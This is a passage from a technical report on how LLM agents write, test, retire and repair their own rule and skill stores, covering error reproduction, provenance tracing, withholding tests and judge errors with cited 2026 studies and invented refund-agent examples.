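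This works only if somebody notices that the mistake has returned and connects it with the old rule. Otherwise, the system will write a new rule from scratch and may repeat the old one's faults. Cui and colleagues have the proposer read the logs of retired rules before it writes new ones. This should help, but they report no case of a retired rule coming back into use.

### What to keep on file

Some systems already keep part of the record a later reviewer would need. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system where experts correct an agent in ordinary language and an LLM turns each correction into a rule. The system records who approved each rule, when, and which cases it was meant for, but it doesn't yet track how each rule performs, and it has no review queue or expiry policy. The system in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) saves the tests run on each rule before adoption, the gains and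 damage those tests showed, and any later violations.

The team should also record why it retired a rule. *Agent Gym* recommends that when a rule constantly corrects the same fault, developers should build the correction into the agent and retire the rule. That rule worked, and the team will need it again if a later version of the agent loses the correction. If the team retired a rule for causing errors, it should test the rule again before restoring it. If it retired a rule because a newer model no longer makes the mistake, it should review the rule whenever the model changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends naming the model in the record, which makes this review easier.

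Keeping everything gives the curator more and more to read, because Cui and colleagues' logs are ordinary text and grow with every forecast. Giving recent verdicts more weight would help the curator adapt faster, but they warn that it could also lose lessons from rare conditions. A summary with links to the full entries could keep the reading manageable, as long as the summary doesn't replace them.

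A team should also delete some rules outright. An error rule written after a mistake with one customer's order may contain the customer's name or address, and an archive would preserve them indefinitely. The team can delete the personal details and keep an entry with the rule's number, the kind of mistake and the reason for removal. But deleting a rule's text doesn't necessarily remove its influence, because other rules or stored examples may repeat the same error.

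## Why deleting a bad rule may not remove its error

An LLM system that writes its own rules learns from records of its past runs, and in some of those runs it was following an earlier rule. If that rule was wrong, the records contain the resulting mistakes, so the system may write the rule again after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026).

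### How a deleted rule comes back

Here is an invented example, in which an agent handles refunds for a shop:

```
Rule 12   If the refund tool times out, send the refund again.
Run 40    Rule 12 in context. The tool times out.
          The agent sends the refund again. Result: success.
Run 41    Same events, same result.
Rule 31   Refunds often take two attempts. Retry after a timeout.
          Written from runs 40 and 41.
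Cleanup   The owner deletes rule 12.
Run 55    Rule 31 in context. The tool times out.
          The agent sends the refund again. Result: success.
```

A refund can go through even though the tool reports a timeout, so trying again pays some customers twice. The system misses this because it counts a run as a success if the customer received a refund. By the time the owner deletes rule 12, rule 31 contains the same mistake. Deleting rule 31 too may not be enough, because an LLM that reads runs 40 and 41 could write the mistake a third time. The owner also has to change the results of those runs to "failure, paid twice". The runs then become evidence for a better rule, which is to look for an existing refund before trying again.

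Removing a detection rule, by contrast, ends its direct effect. The old alerts stay in the archive, but the monitoring software doesn't write new detection rules from them. The mistake can survive if a colleague has copied the pattern into another rule, but a text search will usually find the copy.

Wang and colleagues split the risk of error reproduction into three chances, which multiply:

$$P = q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

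Here $q$ is the chance that the records behind a new rule come from runs with a bad rule in context, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system stores it. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, 18% of newly written rules would be bad, have a bad ancestor, and be stored. The formula covers one new rule at a time and doesn't imply that errors multiply from round to round. An owner can lower $q$ by excluding the affected records, should be able to lower $\alpha$ by correcting their results, and can lower $\eta$ by checking new rules before storage.

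### Keeping the records and discarding the advice

Wang and colleagues propose to make $\eta$ zero by never storing a rule. Their system keeps records of what happened and writes temporary guidance for each task:

1. **Choose a method.** Software looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and checks which ways of using the records worked. It can pass on the raw records, extract action patterns from successful runs, draw up a plan from successful runs, or derive warnings from failed ones.
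2. **Write the guidance.** An LLM writes it from up to five records. Warnings can also draw on one successful run for contrast. Raw records need no extra LLM call.
3. **Do the task and clean up.** The software saves the run and its result, then discards the guidance.

In the refund example, this system would never store rule 31. But the LLM could still read runs 40 and 41, see two successes, and recommend a retry for the current task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still spread through the records.

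They compared temporary guidance with three other designs, in which the agent retrieves records of past runs, stored rules, or both. The tests used three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Three models each went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and the researchers then tested them on separate tasks. They repeated everything with three random seeds. These are some of the final success rates, in percent:

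| Environment and model | No memory | Records | Stored rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| WebShop, Llama-4-Scout | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Average of all nine combinations | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

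Temporary guidance had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations. It scored lower than records and rules together on ScienceWorld with Gemma, and lower than Reflexion, which scored 98.0%, on ALFWorld with Gemma. Stored rules, with or without the records, did worse than plain records alone in seven combinations.

The first row is the most extreme case, because agents with both records and rules did worse than agents with no memory. They averaged 1.15 calls to the model per task, compared with 5.25 for agents with only records, so many of them must have stopped almost immediately. Early stopping can't fully explain the result, though, because agents with only stored rules averaged 1.33 calls per task and still solved 18.9% of the tasks.

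The advantage of temporary guidance also depends on its settings, such as how quickly old results lose weight when the software chooses a method. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, the default value of this setting gave 54.0%, but the three other values that Wang and colleagues tried gave between 44.7% and 48.7%. Plain records scored 50.7%, so a team that adopted the design without tuning it might gain nothing.

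A narrower experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence about storage itself. They used the same system and either discarded the guidance after each task or stored it for later ones. Discarding it was better in all four combinations they tested, by 28.0 and 12.3 points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next. This result is a good reason not to store every piece of advice, at least for a weaker model. The experiment doesn't show whether errors passed from one rule to the next, because stored advice can also do harm when an agent reuses it directly in the wrong situation.

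### Do bad rules really produce bad rules?

Wang and colleagues looked for inherited errors by recording which stored rules were in context during each run and which runs each new rule came from. They flagged a rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tests where it was retrieved than on tests where it wasn't. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

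Wang and colleagues say that this is only an association, and it has a simple alternative explanation. If chores involving a microwave are harder than others, agents will fail more often when they retrieve a rule about microwaves, so the rule will be flagged even if its advice is perfect. New rules from those runs will also be about microwaves and will be flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also do not have the group sizes and did not recheck the totals against the underlying logs.

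The researchers tested the immediate effect of bad advice separately. On 30 tasks in a set of simulated everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without any skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. With the wrong skills, it therefore completed about one task fewer than with none. The experiment ended there, so it did not show whether those runs would lead to new bad skills.

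Researchers could test this directly by planting a faulty rule, letting the system work for a while, deleting the rule, and counting how many later rules repeat the fault. A second system that never had the rule would show how often the fault arises anyway. Until someone runs such a test, error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but its frequency is unknown.

### How closely agents copy their own records

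The evidence that agents imitate the records they retrieve is firmer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output often closely resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. This helps if the stored run was right, but a wrong run leads to another wrong run, which the system may then store too.

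Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, lists results for the four agents in the study. The success rates in percent depended heavily on what each agent stored:

| Task | Fixed set of correct records | Every run added | Only correct runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number from a hidden formula | 67.5 | 55.5 | 71.0 |
| Questions about medical records | 16.8 | 13.1 | 38.5 |
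| Planning a car's path | 40.1 | 32.3 | 51.0 |
| Detecting attacks on connected devices | 71.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |

All four agents did worse when every run was added than when none were. The last column is a best case, because the researchers compared each run with a known answer before storing it. When an LLM judged the runs instead, the results were better than when every run was added, but well below those in the last column.

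Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting a record if the agent had used it in several later tasks and done badly on them on average. When they judged those tasks against correct answers, deletion raised the medical agent's score from 38.7% to 42.1% and the attack detector's from 85.4% to 89.6%. It made little difference to the driving agent and lowered the number-predicting agent's score by about a point. In an earlier version of these experiments, where an LLM judged the tasks, the same kind of deletion lowered the scores of two of the three agents.

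These results concern records of past runs, so they also suggest a risk for temporary guidance. A system that stores no rules can still pass on mistakes through its records, especially if it can't tell which runs were right. Selecting only successful runs helps, but the faulty runs in the refund example would pass that filter.

### Checking a rule before storing it

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, argue that a system should check a skill before storing it, because removing it later can't undo what other skills have inherited from it. They call the damage "structurally irreversible".

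Their system keeps new skills out of the agent's context until they pass four checks. Software first checks each skill's format, then runs the agent on 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill. An LLM then looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Finally, the software adds the surviving skills one at a time and keeps each only if the whole set performs better with it. This step catches skills that are harmless alone but conflict with each other.

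Over five rounds on 50 command-line tasks, the researchers compared this system with one that stored every skill:

| Round | Skills, no checks | Tasks solved | Skills, with checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues tried to repair the unchecked collection, whose score had fallen 12.3 points since round three. Removing eight harmful skills recovered 1.7 points, while removing those eight and everything derived from them recovered 6.7.

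This suggests that removing the source alone may not be enough, but the differences are small. Each task is worth two points, so the first repair raised the score by less than one task, the second raised it by about three, and the fall from 62% to 50% was only six tasks. The confidence intervals around the scores are roughly 30 points wide.

Only the collection of skills changed during the experiment, not the model itself, so the results don't support the word "irreversible". Anyone who had saved the 105 skills from round three could reload them and expect about 62%, but would lose whatever was useful in the later ones. SOCs that keep their detection rules under version control can already restore earlier rules in the same way.

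The 5.6 points that the second repair failed to recover are also poor evidence of inheritance. By then, the researchers had removed all the known descendants, so something else must have caused the remaining loss, perhaps other bad skills or too many skills in the context. Wang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that deleting a rule leaves its descendants in place but the remaining influence "need not be irreversible."

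On 200 tasks from another benchmark, agents with the unchecked collection's final 179 skills scored 65.5%, higher than agents with three hand-written skills (57.5%) but lower than agents with the checked collection (69.0%).

Checks before storage are still a good idea because they keep bad advice away from the agent in the meantime. In the fifth round, leaving out the trial runs lowered the score by 10 points, and leaving out the selection of a compatible set lowered it by 8. However, the system learned its skills from the same 50 tasks, so 72% is an optimistic figure. On 25 separate tasks, the checked skills scored 44% and the hand-written ones 32%, a difference of three tasks.

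Harmful rules can also pass a check. Like the 15-case gate for the parcel rules, 14 trial tasks can easily miss a rare fault. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review new skills on WebShop, which raised the stored-rules design's score from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved skills to the system that uses temporary guidance, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Rule 31 might also pass every check if any refund counts as a success in the trial tasks.

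### What to re-examine after retiring a rule

Retiring a rule should therefore start a search for everything the system derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes all derived entries out of use at once, rebuilds those it can from sources that are still valid, and returns an entry to use only after it passes tests. Six existing memory systems, which don't trace derived entries, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries in use.

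Many of those entries may have been harmless. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 facts about a fictional supply chain, six of them wrong, and had the agents store conclusions drawn from the facts. When they corrected a fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions drawn from it needed repair. A conclusion that needs only one of two facts to be true, for instance, still holds if the other turns out to be false. An error rule drawn from five runs may likewise be sound even if a bad rule influenced one of them.

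*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a policy of deleting derived entries that rest only on the removed source and keeping those with other valid sources. This saves work, but it isn't safe for a conclusion that needs all of its sources. A reviewer should at least read the entries that the policy keeps.

In Chae and colleagues' experiment, agents answered 90.7% of test questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory after the correction, and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. To help find the conclusions that needed repair, an LLM had recorded links between each conclusion and the stored items that supported it. In chains of five steps, following these links reached about half of all derived conclusions, including at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones, so it matters which links a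 system records.

This is further evidence that the error can be undone, though from an easier problem. Each conclusion followed from its facts by a fixed logical formula, so the system could work out the right answer again. No formula determines whether "retry after a timeout" is good advice, so somebody has to judge that from the corrected records.

The search also depends on good provenance links. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected entries stayed in use. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses many entries into a summary may destroy the links a later clean-up would follow. A merged error rule should therefore keep the identifiers of the lessons behind it, not just a count of them.

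Searching for similar wording is a poor substitute for these links. In *PACMI*'s (2026) example of a sold-out hotel, another memory resembles the outdated one but is still valid. But *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) warns that recorded links don't capture every influence, so it makes sense to follow them first and then search the remaining rules for the same mistake worded differently.

For rule 12, the owner would do the following:

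1. **Find the runs** that had rule 12 in context, and correct the results of any that paid a customer twice.
2. **Find the rules** written from those runs, which leads to rule 31, and then the runs that used rule 31.
3. **Take rule 31 out of use** during the review, because another double payment would cost real money. A derived rule about the layout of a report could stay in use until someone has read it.
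4. **Write a replacement** from the corrected records and replay past timeouts with it.
5. **Search the other rules** for advice to repeat a payment, an order or anything else that shouldn't happen twice.

The first step requires a log of which rules were in context during each run. Without that log, every run and every rule since the system adopted rule 12 is suspect.

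## Measuring whether a rule helps before removing it

A log of which rules were in context shows where a bad rule could have done damage. As with the rule about microwaves, a useful rule looks harmful if software retrieves it mainly for hard cases, so comparing the decisions that retrieved a rule with those that didn't can mislead about which rules are bad.

Here is an invented example, in which a refund agent has a rule about disputed charges:

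| | Decisions with the rule | Correct | Decisions without it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed charges | 150 | 60% | 50 | 50% |
| Ordinary refunds | 50 | 96% | 750 | 90% |
| All cases | 200 | 69% | 800 | 87.5% |

The rule improves accuracy on both types of case, but appears to lower it by 18.5 points when the two are combined. Splitting the cases by type corrects this misleading result here, but an owner can only split them by differences that somebody recorded.

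*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) examined systems including ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from both successful and failed runs. Every persistent failure in ReasoningBank followed the retrieval of a lesson from an earlier failure. The study treats this only as an association, because task difficulty could explain it.

### How Cortex decides what to keep

*Cortex* avoids this problem by having an agent do the same task with and without a rule. Samuele Giampieri, an independent researcher, built the tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It tests both rules, which Claude Code loads when the agent reads a matching file, and skills. Cortex writes both after a developer has repeatedly corrected the agent, so both are error rules in practice.

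The test tasks come from the developer's sessions. When a session turns broken code into working code, Cortex saves the broken version, the developer's request and a script that checks the result. The script has to fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code. To test a rule, Cortex has the agent attempt each task three times with the rule and three times without it. Cortex counts only the tasks where the rule entered the agent's context, because otherwise any difference is due to chance.

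The thresholds for adding and deleting mirror each other:

| What Cortex checks | Add a new rule if | Delete an old rule if |
|---|---|---|
| All counted tasks together | adding it gains at least 2 runs | deleting it loses at most 1 run |
| Each task | no task loses more than 1 of its 3 runs | no task loses more than 1 of its 3 runs |
| Tasks that always passed before the change | none loses a run | none loses a run |
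| Use during the test | the rule loaded at least once | the rule loaded at least once |

A skill meets the condition in the last row only if the agent opened it. A rule that never loaded stays in the store, so an error rule for a situation that comes up twice a year would be protected.

Three runs on each side are too few to judge a rule reliably. If a rule affects a single task and raises its pass rate from 60% to 90%, Cortex would still delete the rule about 41% of the time. Cortex can also keep rules that do nothing. If a useless rule loads on five tasks that the agent passes 80% of the time, Cortex will keep it by chance in more than three quarters of tests. When a new rule fails only because some task got worse, Cortex reruns that task before rejecting the rule, but it does no such rerun before deleting an existing rule.

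Giampieri had Cortex build a set of rules from scratch four times in a small Python project with four coding conventions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the model in every role. Across the four runs, Cortex kept 16 rules and two skills. On new tasks that involved the conventions, the pass rate was 55.0 percentage points higher with these rules and skills than with none (95% confidence interval 34.1 to 74.1). On ordinary bugs, where there was no convention to learn, it was 0.8 points lower.

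That is a large effect, but Giampieri designed the tasks so that Haiku would often break the project's conventions, which made a large effect more likely. In the one run that compared the learned rules with the project's own contribution guide, pasted into the standing instructions, the learned rules scored only 11.1 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 22.5). On a real open-source project, the agent seldom needed correcting, and Cortex learned no rules.

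The evidence about deletion is weaker. Giampieri tested deletion on four useful items from one of the runs and four planted items with a known right answer. Cortex kept all four useful items but reached the expected verdict on only two of the planted ones. It kept a useless skill that the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it. Cortex also rejected or reached no verdict on five deliberately harmful suggestions, but the agent never opened two of them, and the other three were tested mostly on tasks the agent already failed.

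### The withholding test, step by step

Cortex needs tasks that an agent can safely repeat. Where no such tasks exist, a withholding test makes the same kind of comparison on live decisions. For the rule about disputed charges, it works like this:

1. The software retrieves rules for a case as usual. If the rule is not among them, the case is not part of the test.
2. In a random 20% of the remaining cases, the software leaves the rule out. It also leaves the place empty, because filling it with the next-best rule would turn the test into a comparison of two rules.
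3. The software logs the random choice. The case counts as "with the rule" even if the agent ignored it, since a rule that agents ignore is a less useful rule.
4. Someone judges the outcome without knowing whether the rule was present.
5. The owner compares the success rates in the two groups and works out the margin of error.

The random choice comes after retrieval, so the two groups differ in difficulty only by chance. In the invented example, the 200 decisions that retrieved the rule would split into about 160 with it and 40 without it. Expected accuracy is 69% with the rule and 60% without, so the test would show a nine-point benefit where the log showed an apparent loss of 18.5 points. But with only 40 decisions in the smaller group, the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 points.

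Withholding a useful rule to test it lets some mistakes happen, so a rule meant to prevent double payments should be tested in a copy of the payment system.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use random withholding while they train a model. Their training method already has the model attempt each task several times. The system, TrackRL, decides at random for each attempt which of the retrieved skills to include, so the test requires no extra runs. For one skill and one group of attempts, it calculates

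$$d = \frac{c^+}{n^+} - \frac{c^-}{n^-}, \qquad w = \frac{n^+ n^-}{n^+ + n^-},$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the successes among them. The estimated effect is the average of $d$ across groups, weighted by $w$. Eight attempts get a weight of 2 if they split evenly but only 0.875 if seven have the skill and one doesn't. TrackRL also gives older comparisons less weight, because the model changes during training.

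### Rules that arrive together

Most systems retrieve several rules for each case. If a useless rule is always retrieved with a good one, both have the same record in an ordinary log. Zhu and colleagues call this free-riding. Deciding separately and at random whether to include each retrieved rule prevents it, because each of the two then sometimes appears without the other.

Duplicates remain a problem. Suppose two rules contain the same advice, and having either one raises the success rate from 50% to 80%:

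| Test | Measured effect of one rule |
|---|---|
| Remove it and keep the other | 0 points |
| Withhold each separately in 10% of cases | 3 points |
| Withhold each separately in 50% of cases | 15 points |

All three results are right, but they measure different things. The first row has the same weakness as the record of two detection rules that back each other up, so the second rule must be retested after the first is removed. *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires this retesting for its guarantee on removing skills one after another, and Cortex deletes one rule before it tests the next.

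The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages a rule's effect over all possible selections of the other rules. For one rule in a store of 20, there are 524,288 selections, so an owner could test only a sample. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses this idea to audit a store of skills, and reports that many decisions to accept or reject a skill were based on margins of about one standard error. A test of a single skill could detect only differences of about four points or more, roughly ten times those margins.

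### When the judge passes bad work

A script can check whether code works, but many decisions never receive a true label. An LLM judge can label them instead, and its mistakes then affect which rules are kept.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, describe a system that writes skills from failed programming tasks and retires those with poor records. After at least 100 trials, it retires a skill if

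$$\frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}} \le -0.10,$$

which means a success rate of 45% or less. On 40 held-out tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 started at about 26% and averaged 58% over the last ten of 100 rounds. In another version, the system could retire a skill after 20 trials if its failures at least equalled its successes. The improvement disappeared, and the score ended 1.9 points lower than it began. The researchers changed the number of trials and the threshold together, but the result is still a good argument for patience.

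The score doesn't account for how well the model does without the skill, which a withholding test would measure. A skill that raises success on very hard tasks from 20% to 40% scores −0.20 and is removed, while one that cuts success on easy tasks from 90% to 70% scores +0.40 and is kept. Zhang and colleagues prove that performance can't fall far below its level without skills, but the proof assumes that the score measures the difference a skill makes. Their settings also put the guaranteed minimum 35 points below a baseline of 26%, which is less than zero, so the proof guarantees nothing in this experiment.

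*Ratchet*'s results come from tests that always grade the same code the same way. A more lenient judge could stop retirement altogether. Let $s$ be the true success rate with a skill and $\varphi$ the share of failures that the judge passes. If the judge never rejects good work, it records a success rate of $s + (1-s)\varphi$, and the system can retire the skill only if

$$\varphi \le \frac{0.45 - s}{1 - s}.$$

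| True success rate with the skill | Retirement stops if the judge passes more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% of failures |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 8% |

If the judge passes half of all bad work, the system will keep even a skill that fails every time. More trials don't help, because the skill's record converges on the wrong value.

In *The Blind Curator* (2026), the same researchers caused this failure in an experiment. They started with a grader that made no random errors and added known kinds of error to its results. The main task was writing reports, and they ran a second check on code generation. False passes stopped retirement once they exceeded a sharp threshold, but equal errors in both directions did not stop it.

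The formula helps explain this odd result. Suppose a skill has a true success rate of 30%. A judge that passes 25% of failures records a 47.5% success rate, so the skill is kept. If the judge also rejects 25% of successes, it records 40%, and the skill is removed. The second judge is less accurate overall, but its false passes and false rejections partly cancel out.

An owner may not notice that retirement has stopped. Skills keep leaving the store in *Ratchet* because it also limits the number of active skills and drops the lowest-scoring one when it needs room. In *The Blind Curator*, average results held steady except where false passes also left the system with too few recorded failures to write new skills from, and there the quality of the work fell.

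The researchers recommend first testing the judge on work with known defects. If it passes 10 of 50 defective pieces, the true rate at which it passes defective work is probably between 11% and 33%. That range is too wide to show whether the system could retire a skill with a 30% success rate, so 50 pieces may not be enough. The test pieces should also be as difficult as the real work. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge without reference answers can evaluate a task only as well as it can solve it.

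Some judges are probably good enough. *EvoSpatial* (2026), which describes agents that build up skills for spatial reasoning, found that its judge accepted 8% of unsupported uses of skills and tools and agreed with humans 85.3% of the time. With a judge that wrongly accepts 8%, *Ratchet*'s rule could still retire any skill with a true success rate below about 40%.

Comparing decisions with and without a rule is also less sensitive to the judge's errors than using the rule's own record. If the judge has the same error rates in both groups, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $1 - \varphi - \psi$, where $\psi$ is the share of good work that the judge rejects. With $\varphi$ at 45% and $\psi$ at zero, a rule that lowers success by 20 points still appears to lower it by 11. The owner can still detect the harm but needs more cases to do so.

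A rule can change the judge's errors, however. For example, an instruction to describe every check in detail might make bad work look more convincing. Suppose the judge passes all successful work, and the rule lowers true success from 65% to 60% but raises the share of failures that the judge passes from 10% to 40%. The recorded success rate then rises from 68.5% to 76%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing models, where correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the judge's errors can produce a confident result in the wrong direction. An owner should therefore test the judge separately on work done with the rule and work done without it.

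### Rules that a model has outgrown

A good rule can become unnecessary when the model improves. One of the four rule sets in *Cortex* raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 66.7 points but Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6 (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 13.9). Sonnet already followed most of the conventions. The deletion test then marked two of the set's four items as removable.

A rule can also make no difference because the model fails with it and without it. To separate the two cases, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, compared two ways of choosing skills to retire, using 844 skills and the model Qwen3.6-27B:

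| Retire a skill if | Share retired where the model succeeds either way | Share retired where the model fails either way |
|---|---|---|
| its effect is smaller than 10 points | 61% | 58% |
| the model scores at least 0.8 without it | 77% | 0% |

The zero follows from the definitions, since a model that fails can't score 0.8. In a fairer comparison, the researchers classified skills by one task and applied the two methods to another. The methods then retired 45% and 14% of the skills that didn't help a failing model, although these percentages are based on only 29 decisions.

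A high score without the skill may also mean that the task was too easy to test the skill. Wang and colleagues therefore accept a score only if the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. This check rejected nearly half of the tasks on which Qwen scored 0.8 or more.

Retiring a rule that doesn't help a failing model is less of a mistake in a private rule store than Wang and colleagues suggest. They have public libraries in mind, where one skill serves many models and retiring it wrongly hides it from users. The owner of a private store can remove the rule from the model's context and try to write a better one. In a trial on SkillsBench tasks, neither method detectably lowered the average score, whereas removing every skill lowered it by 19.1 points.

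Scoring the model without the rule is also a poor test when mistakes are expensive. If a model avoids double payments 85% of the time without the rule, it passes the 0.8 threshold, and this method would retire the rule even if it raised that rate to 99%. At least 39 of the 223 skills the method retired were still improving Qwen's score by 0.1 or more.

Whichever method an owner uses, the verdict applies only to the model tested. Across four models, 37% of skills received contradictory verdicts. Testing a skill on several tasks is also better than repeating one task. Wang and colleagues estimate that running each skill once on each of three tasks would misclassify 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running it three times on the same task.

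### Waiting for a clear result

TrackRL uses both reasons for getting rid of a skill, harm and a model that no longer needs it. Let $u$ be the skill's estimated effect, $m$ the model's success rate when the software withholds the skill, and $\text{SE}$ the standard error of each estimate. TrackRL removes a skill as harmful if

$$u + \lambda\,\text{SE}(u) < 0$$

and retires it as outgrown if

$$u \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m - \lambda\,\text{SE}(m) \ge \max(b, m_{\min}).$$

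Here $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is, $m_{\min}$ is a fixed minimum, and $b$ is the model's success rate on the same type of task without any skills of that kind. Including $b$ keeps every skill from looking outgrown when tasks are easy.

With $\lambda = 2$, a skill that seems to lower success by 6 points is removed if the standard error is 2 points but kept if it is 4. If the model succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts without a skill, TrackRL estimates $m$ at 0.88, with a lower limit of about 0.80. New skills cannot be removed until they have a minimum number of comparisons, which is consistent with the poor results of early retirement in *Ratchet*.

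Zhu and colleagues report better results than earlier skill-based training methods on household and app tasks, but TrackRL's treatment of skills it judges harmful seems too strict. TrackRL reassesses skills throughout training, so a harmless skill has many chances to cross the limit by bad luck. The system then permanently excludes that skill and blocks new ones that resemble it. An outgrown skill can return if the model starts failing again, and a skill removed as harmful should at least be eligible for a second test.

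### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

All these tests measure a rule against the rest of the store, and the store's contents depend partly on chance. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory systems three times each on three web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini. The systems were ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from successful runs.

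On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. An early success or failure changes what the system stores, which affects later tasks and the lessons stored from them. Across both systems and all parts of the benchmarks, the gap was wider with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap estimated from three runs is very rough and both systems share the same baseline.

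Task order made a bigger difference. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, ReasoningBank improved the success rate by 1.5 points in the usual order, which starts with easy tasks, but this gain could easily be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Shuffling significantly reduced performance in six of eight comparisons across two benchmarks, although ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on the second.

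A lenient judge can't explain these losses, because the researchers gave both systems the true result of every task. Some of ReasoningBank's stored lessons sounded sensible but were impossible to follow, such as advice to request data directly through a program's API when the agent could only use a browser. Clearer descriptions of the environment and more detailed feedback recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

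A company can test whether its rule store helps by sending a small random share of tasks to the same agent with an empty store. If the agent does just as well on those tasks, the store isn't helping overall, even if many of its rules passed their individual tests.

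## A worked audit of a self-written rule store

Comparing an agent with and without its rule store shows whether the store helps overall, but the owner still has to decide what to do with each rule. The following illustration applies the review routines to an invented store. It belongs to a shop whose agent handles refunds and complaints, and the agent wrote all 400 rules after its own mistakes. The agent makes 10,000 decisions a month. Software retrieves five rules for each, or 50,000 retrievals in all:

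| Group | Rules | Retrievals a month | Average per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 20 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Middle | 180 | 19,000 | about 106 |
| Rare | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |

Real stores can be very uneven too. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes game-playing agents that stored 3,262 memories, only 632 (19%) of which ever came up without an agent searching for them.

Some of the unevenness comes from the retrieval software, so a rule can be used often without being good. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) measured this unevenness in simulations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every entry gets equal use and close to 1 if one entry gets nearly all of it. In one simulation, the coefficient rose from 0.35 without retrieval to 0.63 with a retrieval method based on how often entries had been used. The shop's store is more uneven, at about 0.73.

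### A rule that repairs 120 mistakes and causes 320

The agent wrote Rule 17, one of the busy rules, after refunding a coat that a customer had returned 45 days after buying it. The rule reads, "Decline refunds requested more than 30 days after purchase." The shop has a 30-day limit, but it doesn't apply to faulty goods.

Over about seven months, software retrieves the rule for 10,000 decisions:

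| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Wrong without the rule | 300 |
| Wrong decisions that the rule repairs | −120 |
| Right decisions that the rule spoils (3.3% of 9,700) | +320 |
| Wrong with the rule | 500 |

The rule repairs 40% of the mistakes and leaves 96.7% of the right decisions alone, but it raises the error rate from 3% to 5% because there are about 32 right decisions for every wrong one. Axelsson's problem with rare attacks is similar. Even if the rule repaired all 300 mistakes, its 320 harmful applications would leave the agent with slightly more mistakes than before.

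Let $e$ be the error rate without the rule, $r$ the share of mistakes it repairs and $h$ the share of right decisions it spoils. The rule reduces errors only if

$$h < \frac{r\,e}{1-e}.$$

For rule 17 the limit is 0.4 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 1.2%. The limit depends heavily on how good the model already is:

| Error rate without the rule | Highest tolerable rate of harm, if the rule repairs 40% of mistakes |
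|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 3% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

A rule that turns 1% of correct decisions into errors is worth keeping while the model errs 3% of the time. If a better model errs only 1% of the time and nothing else changes, the same rule does more harm than good.
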